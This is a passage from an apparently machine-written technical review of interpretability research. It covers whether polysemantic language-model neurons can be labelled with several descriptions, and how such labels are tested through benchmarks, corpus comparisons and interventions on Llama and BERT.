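so the method chooses two. For the neuron that responds to weekdays, months, saucepans and knives, it would probably choose calendar words and kitchen tools. That is a reasonable answer, but it reflects the silhouette's preference and not a fact about the neuron.

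The index is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the new ranking of channels correlated with the original at only about 0.42. An individual channel's score is therefore weak evidence, although they call the rankings robust.

They also tested the groups by editing images. For ten high-scoring channels in layer 4, they replaced the patch that activated the channel most and measured the change in activation. A different patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from the channel's other group lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated channel. Pasting a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the groups are causally relevant, and the results suggest that some difference between the groups affects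 the channel.

The drop after inserting a patch from the other group is puzzling, though. That patch was among the 50 that activated the channel most, so if both groups contain real triggers, it should have kept the activation fairly high. Perhaps it matched its new surroundings less well than a patch from the same group, which came from a similar image. A clearer test would paste patches from each group into the same neutral image. If the channel has two triggers, patches from both groups should raise its activation well above what random patches produce. A similar test for a language model's neuron could insert "Tuesday" and "saucepan" into the same neutral sentence.

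### Do the labels hold in other texts?

All these methods can find only meanings that occur in their data. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter. BERT is an older language model that reads whole sentences. The "neurons" in this study are entries of BERT's final hidden state at a marker token that represents the sentence, not MLP neurons.

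Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three corpora. In Quora questions, its top sentences were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described characters taking out objects (a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie). Someone who had only one corpus could easily have given the unit only one label.

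Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained the sentences that most strongly activated some unit or a random sample.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction in the hidden state | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

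Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. Random directions yielded patterns just as often as units did, so a clear pattern in a unit's top sentences is no evidence that the unit has a special role in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its hidden space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be similar. The sentences that lie furthest in a given direction are often neighbours, so they may share a subject that has nothing to do with the direction. Readers also find patterns too readily, and one annotator found them about three times as often as another.

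Some directions have a consistent meaning. The team sorted each corpus into five bands by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. In any single corpus, this happened for 23–30% of unit-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far above the chance rate for four corpora. Most trends found in one corpus therefore don't hold in all four.

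The illusion can cause two opposite errors in labeling neurons. A label set from one corpus is incomplete if the unit really responds to songs, dates and people taking things out of pockets. But if some of these patterns appear only because similar sentences cluster together, a label set from all the corpora includes meanings that the unit doesn't have. To tell which error is more likely, one could write new sentences about songs in the style of Wikipedia or a novel. If the unit responds to them more than to other sentences in that style, the label probably describes a real trigger.

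Pooling the corpora may hide meanings. For most units and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the ten strongest activations didn't overlap, so one corpus could supply every sentence at the top of a pooled list. Keeping a separate list for each corpus is safer. A few unusual sentences can also dominate the lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 units. But leaving out these sentences didn't remove the illusion.

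It isn't clear how far the result carries over to MLP neurons. The nonlinearity in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, so there is more reason to expect a single neuron to differ from a random direction. The labels may depend on the corpus either way. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges, citing the BERT study, that labels drawn from one corpus may miss patterns that are rare or absent in it. PRISM uses only a web crawl, while NeuronScope combines web text with chatbot conversations.

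### Tests with a known answer

The most direct test of whether a pipeline recovers a neuron's meanings is to run it on a unit whose meanings are already known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions for testing interpretability methods, including 60 artificial units that each respond to two known concepts.

To make one of these units, they told the language model Vicuna-13B to answer 1 if a word was associated with either of two concepts, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports", and 0 otherwise. The unit's activation is the probability that Vicuna assigns to 1. Another 140 units respond to one concept each. In these units, words that people had listed for the concept scored 0.85 on average and words listed for other concepts scored 0.08, so Vicuna follows the instruction fairly well.

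The benchmark tested three ways of describing the units, each producing a single written description per unit. In the first, a language model received ten words, two of which fitted the unit, along with the unit's responses. In the second, it chose its own words to test. In the third, it started with the ten words and could then test more. The instructions for choosing words were to give all the concepts a unit responded to, as there might be several. With GPT-4, now an old model, the three methods had average scores of 0.89, 0.56 and 0.89 respectively across one-concept and two-concept units together.

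These scores say little about whether GPT-4 found both concepts. To score a description, a second model sees it with three words and has to choose the one that activates the unit, so chance is one in three. Suppose that a description covers only winter sports. If half the test words concern winter sports and the second model guesses on the rest, the description will score

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\approx 0.67,$$

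or twice the chance level, after missing half the unit's meaning. Schwettmann and colleagues do report that complex functions were usually harder to describe than simple ones.

The choice of examples could also hide a concept. If the two fitting words are drawn at random from two lists of ten words, one for each concept, both will illustrate the same concept about 47% of the time. A model that chooses its own words can correct for this only if it tries a wide range of them. GPT-4 tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a unit that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*.

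Earlier tests with known answers were much smaller. Schwettmann and colleagues mention a set of 19 synthetic neuron puzzles from Bills and colleagues, and another team's set of 54 text modules with known topics. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition also mix known features, but these networks take lists of numbers as input, so an explainer would have no texts to read.

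Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope reports a test on units with known mixtures. One could construct such units by combining features that have one well-tested label each. If $a_A(x)$ and $a_B(x)$ are the activations of two such features on text $x$, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their maximums, a combined unit could have the activation

$$a(x) = \frac{a_A(x)}{m_A} + \frac{a_B(x)}{m_B} .$$

Dividing by the maximums keeps one feature from dominating just because its scale is larger. The pipeline would receive only the texts and $a(x)$, as it would for a real neuron. Its labels could then be compared with the known ones. Different combinations would test for different errors.

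| Combined unit | Correct result | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays alone | One meaning | Splitting one meaning by subject |
| Weekdays plus kitchen tools, equally common | Two meanings | Merging them, or missing one |
| Weekdays plus kitchen tools, with tools 50 times rarer | Two meanings | Missing a rare meaning |
| Weekdays *minus* kitchen tools | Two meanings, with opposite signs | Ignoring negative activations |

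The test should count how many of the known meanings have an accurate label, how many labels repeat a meaning, and how many match no known meaning. PRISM always writes five labels, so on a unit with two meanings at least three would be repeats or mistakes. Merging similar labels before scoring would remove the penalty for harmless repeats, but not for mistakes.

Combined units would probably be easier to label than real neurons, because someone has already found an accurate label for every part. A real neuron may also respond to things that nobody can name. Schwettmann and colleagues describe their own benchmark as a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities, and the same would be true of a test on combined units. A pipeline that failed on weekdays and kitchen tools would be hard to trust on a real neuron, but a pipeline could pass and still miss meanings that people have no words for.

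## Do several labels help to explain or change what the model does?

Suppose someone wants to know why a model gave a certain answer, and finds that our weekday neuron was strongly active on the prompt. Its labels are weekdays and kitchen tools for positive activations and, say, court rulings for negative ones. To explain the answer with these labels, the person first has to work out which of them applies to this prompt. If they then want to change the answer by adjusting the neuron, they also need to know what else the adjustment will affect.

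### Which label applies to a new text?

Choi and colleagues saw "bible" neurons fire on unrelated texts, which is a real case of this problem. If superposition is the cause, these neurons have other meanings that their labels leave out. But the labels could also be too narrow. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" might respond to any two numbers joined by a colon, so that it fires on "7:30" for the same reason as on "John 3:16". In that case, a single broader label would be enough.

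If a neuron does have several labels, there are a few ways to choose between them.

| Check | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the activation | The activation | Can't separate meanings on the same side |
| Nearest exemplar group | An encoder and the centre of each group | Chooses by topic, whatever made the neuron fire |
| Simulation with each label in turn | A simulator | Depends on the simulator's skill |
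| Attribution to earlier tokens or units | The model's weights | Different causes can share one meaning |
| Editing the text | A few more runs of the model | The edit may change other things too |

Suppose a recipe says to leave the dough until Sunday, and the neuron's activation at "Sunday" is 6. The activation is positive, which rules out the label for court rulings. Choosing the label with the nearest group of exemplars would probably give "kitchen tools", because the whole text is about cooking. A good simulator would correctly choose "names of weekdays", since it would predict a high activation at "Sunday" from that label and almost none from "kitchen tools". If replacing "Sunday" with "later" lowered the activation, that would confirm the choice.

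This check also needs a maximum distance, beyond which it rejects all the labels. Without one, it would always choose the label of the nearest exemplar group, even when the neuron is firing for a reason that none of its labels covers.

The words just before an activation may not be enough to explain it. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, someone who looks only at the highlighted word and its neighbours can easily miss the cause.

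The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* chooses between a neuron's labels by sign, and PURE can use attribution to assign a new image to one of a neuron's two groups. No published tool seems to choose between several labels of the same sign for a language model's neuron. Building one wouldn't be hard, because PRISM already calculates a centre for every group, and trying three labels in Transluce's simulator takes only three runs.

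### One output vector for every meaning

Knowing which label applies doesn't make it possible to change that meaning alone. If someone replaces the neuron's activation $a$ with $a'$, the direct effect on the model's score for word $k$ is roughly

$$\Delta \ell_k \approx (a'-a)\,(q_k\cdot v),$$

where $v$ is the neuron's output vector and $q_k$ is the vector that the model uses to read off the score for that word. (This ignores the later layers and the final normalisation.) Nothing in the formula depends on why the neuron fired. If "Sunday" and "saucepan" both produce an activation of 6, silencing the neuron subtracts $6v$ in both cases.

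Silencing the neuron to stop a chatbot from recommending saucepans will therefore also affect its answers about dates. If three quarters of the neuron's strong activations come from weekdays, three quarters of the places where silencing has a large direct effect will be unrelated to saucepans.

Polarity is the exception, because positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions and are easy to treat separately. One can set the positive activations to zero and leave the negative ones unchanged. To strengthen the positive side, one can double only the positive activations. Adding 5 to every activation would also strengthen that side, but it would change a −5 on a court ruling to 0 and remove the neuron's effect there.

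To separate meanings on the same side, one has to decide for each text whether to intervene. Any of the checks in the table could be used to decide. For example, one could silence the neuron only when "kitchen tools" fits the text better than "weekdays". This would still change the output along $v$, but only on the intended texts.

### Changing only one range of activations

Haider and colleagues tested a simple switch of this kind, based on their activation ranges for classes of text. To erase a class, they set a neuron's activation to zero only when it fell inside that class's range. For comparison, they also silenced the same neurons completely. In Llama-3.2-3B, these were the 30% of neurons with the highest activations for the class.

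The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token in ordinary text, and it was 7.0 before any change.

| Dataset and method | Loss on the target class | Loss on other classes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, whole neurons | 93 | 66 | 12.8 |
| AG-News, ranges | 94 | 48 | 8.0 |
| Emotions, whole neurons | 80 | 70 | 11.6 |
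| Emotions, ranges | 80 | 59 | 8.1 |
| DBPedia-14, whole neurons | 99 | 91 | 12.2 |
| DBPedia-14, ranges | 99 | 66 | 7.9 |

Silencing the ranges removed the target class as thoroughly as silencing whole neurons and did less damage to the other classes, but the damage was still large. On AG-News, accuracy on the other classes fell from 100% to 52% with ranges and to 34% with whole neurons. Overlap between the ranges probably explains much of the damage they caused. The results were better in a GPT-2 model trained for the classification tasks. On DBPedia-14, it lost 78 points on the target class and only 1.5 on the other classes, where silencing whole neurons lost 15.

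Some of the advantage may come from changing fewer activations. Setting the same number of activations to zero at random would be a useful control. Haider and colleagues also tried a gentler method, which suppresses each activation by an amount that depends on its distance from the class average. This method raised perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6 and kept the loss on other classes below 30 points.

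These experiments changed hundreds of hidden-state coordinates at a time near the end of the model, so they don't show what changing a single MLP neuron would do. The method also requires texts already sorted into classes. For our weekday neuron, it would work only if weekdays and kitchen tools produced clearly different activation levels, which we can't tell from their labels.

### Do labels for inputs predict effects?

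A label can describe a neuron's inputs correctly but explain little about how the model uses the neuron. Huang and colleagues used interventions to test for this in the second half of their 2023 audit of OpenAI's labels.

Testing a neuron with a label about years requires a task that depends on the year and that the model always solves, such as completing "The year after 2010 is". The test then has three steps.

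1. Run the model on a second prompt, such as "The year after 1985 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the first prompt again with the neuron set to the recorded value.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2011 to 1986.

If the neuron carried the year to the rest of the model, the swap should change the answer. Huang and colleagues found little or no sign of such effects, even for these high-scoring labels.

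The test is hard for a single neuron to pass. If 50 neurons together encode the year, swapping any one of them may leave the answer unchanged, even if all 50 labels are accurate. The result is a good reason not to expect that changing a neuron chosen by its label will control the concept, but it doesn't prove that the labels were wrong about which inputs activate the neurons.

Another part of the audit suggests how widely such information is spread across neurons. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from neuron activations whether a text fitted a label. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60 with the neuron whose label matched best and 0.29 with a random neuron from the layer. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 for neurons with matching labels and 0.69 for random ones. So a classifier can detect a concept from a group of neurons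 whose labels don't mention it, and detecting a concept in a neuron's activation isn't evidence that the model uses that neuron for it.

### Labels for what a neuron promotes

Since the output vector is known, one can also write a label for the effect directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to do this. VocabProj multiplies the normalised output vector by the model's table of words, which gives every word a score:

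$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

An explainer then reads the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts, forces the neuron to a high activation, and gives the explainer the words whose scores changed most. Both methods take much less compute than searching a large corpus for exemplars.

One projection gives a ranked list of words that covers both positive and negative activations, since negative activations promote the words at the bottom. A neuron with five input labels therefore has only one list of words that it directly promotes or suppresses.

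Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the new labels with exemplar-based ones, including Transluce's, on 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on sparse autoencoder features in several models. In their input test, which is similar to the ones described earlier, a model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the unit more on average. In the output test, the model being studied continues openings such as "I think" while the researchers hold the unit's activation high. A judge then compares the label with three sets of these texts, two of them from random other units, and the label passes if the judge picks the set from the labeled unit. A label would pass by chance about half the time on the input test and a third of the time on the output test.

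On the input test, Transluce's labels passed for 90% of the neurons, TokenChange's for 74% and VocabProj's for 71%. The order reversed on the output test, where the labels based on output did better. Across models, the gaps on either test were often large, up to 15–30 percentage points. Labels that combined input and output information generally did best, although Transluce's did slightly better on the input test.

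VocabProj reaches 71% even though its labels use no information about which texts activate the neuron. What many neurons respond to must therefore be related to what they promote, as we would expect from the enrichment neurons that Gerstner and Schütze describe.

Placing the labels side by side worked well, as did giving the explainer both kinds of data. Asking a model to summarise the finished labels in a single description gave consistently worse results. This is some of the best evidence for keeping separate labels, although the labels here describe input and output, not different meanings on the input side.

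### Can unrelated triggers share one effect?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of a feature whose input label is about competition in business and finance and whose output label is about war. The feature seems to have a single function, promoting the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but it would look polysemantic if the two labels were listed together without being marked as input and output.

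Several input labels could similarly reflect a single role in the model. Suppose a neuron has the seemingly unrelated labels "names of months", "chapter headings" and "bus routes". In all three kinds of text, the next token is often a number. If the neuron's output vector promotes numbers, the three have the same role for the model, and the label "a number is likely next" explains more than the other three together. Methods that group exemplars by topic or by upstream cause will split such a neuron into several labels.

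Later layers process what a neuron adds and could treat it differently in different contexts, so the output vector alone doesn't show whether several labels help. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) provides some evidence from an image model. A second-order effect is the part of a neuron's influence that reaches the output through later attention layers. In a 12-layer version of CLIP, each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and only neurons in fairly late layers had significant effects. Each neuron's largest effects were approximately rank 1, meaning that they lay close to a single line, even after later attention layers had processed them.

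This result fits the idea that a neuron's different triggers lead to one kind of change in the output, but that change can have more than one meaning. If a single direction points partly towards "weekday" and partly towards "saucepan", activating the neuron promotes both. The result concerns only the strongest effects, in a model that compares images with captions. Language models have many more layers in which the context could alter a neuron's effect.

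### From the answer back to the neurons

Huang and colleagues started from a label and looked for an effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues instead measured which neurons contributed to an answer and then read those neurons' labels.

Their main benchmark was subject–verb agreement, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their contribution to this choice, kept the real activations of the top ones, and replaced all the others with their averages. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, the quality of a circuit $C$ is

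$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ has every neuron at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the score close to 0.

About 200 neurons were enough to get close to the ideal on both tests, counting a neuron once for each token where it contributes. The same task takes a similar number of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient, but they used the coordinates of the block's output, which takes about 100 times as many units as using its hidden layer. Arora and colleagues also used a better method for measuring contributions.

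They then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high contributions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected 23 of these whose signed labels in Transluce's database were especially meaningful, and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable number changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

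They also varied a single neuron, L23/N8079−, across all 50 questions in the dataset. For most questions, this alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron's label, about state capitals, fits that effect well.

This is a much better result for labels than Huang and colleagues obtained, but the neurons were selected differently. Arora and colleagues knew from the start that the neurons affected the answer, and they left out more than 90% of them to keep those with meaningful labels. The experiment shows that some signed labels help to explain a circuit, but not how often a label would mislead someone who had to use all 257.

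Other tasks in the same paper show how a label can miss what a neuron contributes.

| Neuron and sign | Label in Transluce's database, shortened | What Arora and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| L19/N12056− | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English |
| L17/N4140+ | Words for qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| L21/N10677− | "And" before lists | Contributes when a sum ends in 1 |
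| L28/N10436− | Years, in text about US presidents or history | Contributes when a sum ends in 7 |

The findings in the first two rows come from rereading the exemplars for neurons in the agreement circuit. Arora and colleagues found plural forms on both sides of L19/N12056, with plural subjects on one side and plural verbs in Spanish and Portuguese on the other, although the neuron's two database labels look unrelated. The label for the positive side is about the word "podem", Portuguese for "they can".

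The last two rows come from 10,000 addition problems. The contribution of L21/N10677− separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. Its label may still be accurate for the web pages and chats that Transluce searched. More labels from the same exemplars probably wouldn't have helped, because few of those texts would require the model to add numbers. The explainer needs examples from a task to find a neuron's role in it.

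### Labels for groups of neurons

Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons in their circuits as a limitation, since even a few hundred are too many for a person to interpret. In *ADAG*, they address this by grouping a circuit's neurons and labeling the groups using only the prompts under study. These labels describe what the neurons did on those prompts, so nobody has to choose them from a general list.

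For each prompt, ADAG calculates how much every input token contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer. If $p$ is the similarity between two neurons' inputs and $q$ the similarity between their effects, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on the prompt is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

Two neurons with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ score only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the score is 0. This matters because Arora and colleagues often saw neurons with similar triggers and opposite effects. When they used *k*-means to make 16 groups, 14% of the pairs within groups had completely opposite effects, compared with 0.1% for their own method. A user who grouped neurons by their input labels could easily put neurons with opposite effects together too, and then find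 that they cancelled each other out.

The automated labels scored about as well as an expert's on the input side (0.77 and 0.78) when tested on eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question. They scored higher than the expert's for effects on the answer (0.81 and 0.65).

Arora and colleagues ran a more practical test with a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking leftover pills. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers to the original prompt. The researchers then silenced or doubled one group of neurons at a time and generated 50 answers for each change.

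| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful answers when silenced | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The groups clearly affect the model's behaviour, but most of their labels are a poor guide to how. Silencing the first group, "safety redirect", made harmful answers much more common, as its label suggests. The second group's label refers to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt and doesn't suggest the group's large effect on safety. The "medication safety deflection" group has almost the same meaning as "safety redirect", but silencing it eliminated the harmful answers. Silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. According to Arora and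 colleagues, the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" seems to be responsible for following instructions in general.

Some of these changes also damaged the answers. Silencing the "safety redirect" group raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Even with labels that cover both inputs and effects, someone who wants to alter a model's behaviour would still have to try each change and measure the result.

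### Naming a mixture and separating it

The main argument for label sets is that they take less work, because neurons are already part of the model and labelling them doesn't require training a sparse autoencoder. Neurons also reproduce the model's computation exactly, while an autoencoder leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues add that autoencoder features can be polysemantic too. For someone about to silence a neuron, a list with two unrelated labels is an easy way to spot possible side effects that a single label would miss.

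Critics can reply that a list of labels names the concepts mixed in a neuron without separating them. A user who reads "weekdays; kitchen tools" still has only one activation and one output vector to work with. Huang and colleagues question whether neurons are the right unit, because the important structure is probably spread across many of them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide units that one can change separately, which adding labels to a neuron can't do.

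Label sets might still help to separate meanings if people use them to choose groups of neurons. Suppose that $n$ neurons all respond to weekdays, and that each also has a second meaning which it shares with none of the others. If each output vector is the sum of a common weekday part $d$ and a private part $e_i$, then activating all of them equally adds

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d+e_i) = n\,d+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i .$$

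If the parts all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the weekday part of the sum is $\sqrt n$ times as long as the rest. With 25 neurons it is five times as long, compared with equally long in a single neuron. Silencing the group is also selective, since it removes the output of 25 neurons on a text about weekdays but of only one on a text about kitchen tools.

A database with one label per side would miss any of these neurons whose only label was "kitchen tools", while a search through label sets could find them all. But the calculation assumes that their output vectors share a weekday part. Input labels can't guarantee this, so the search would also have to check what each neuron promotes.
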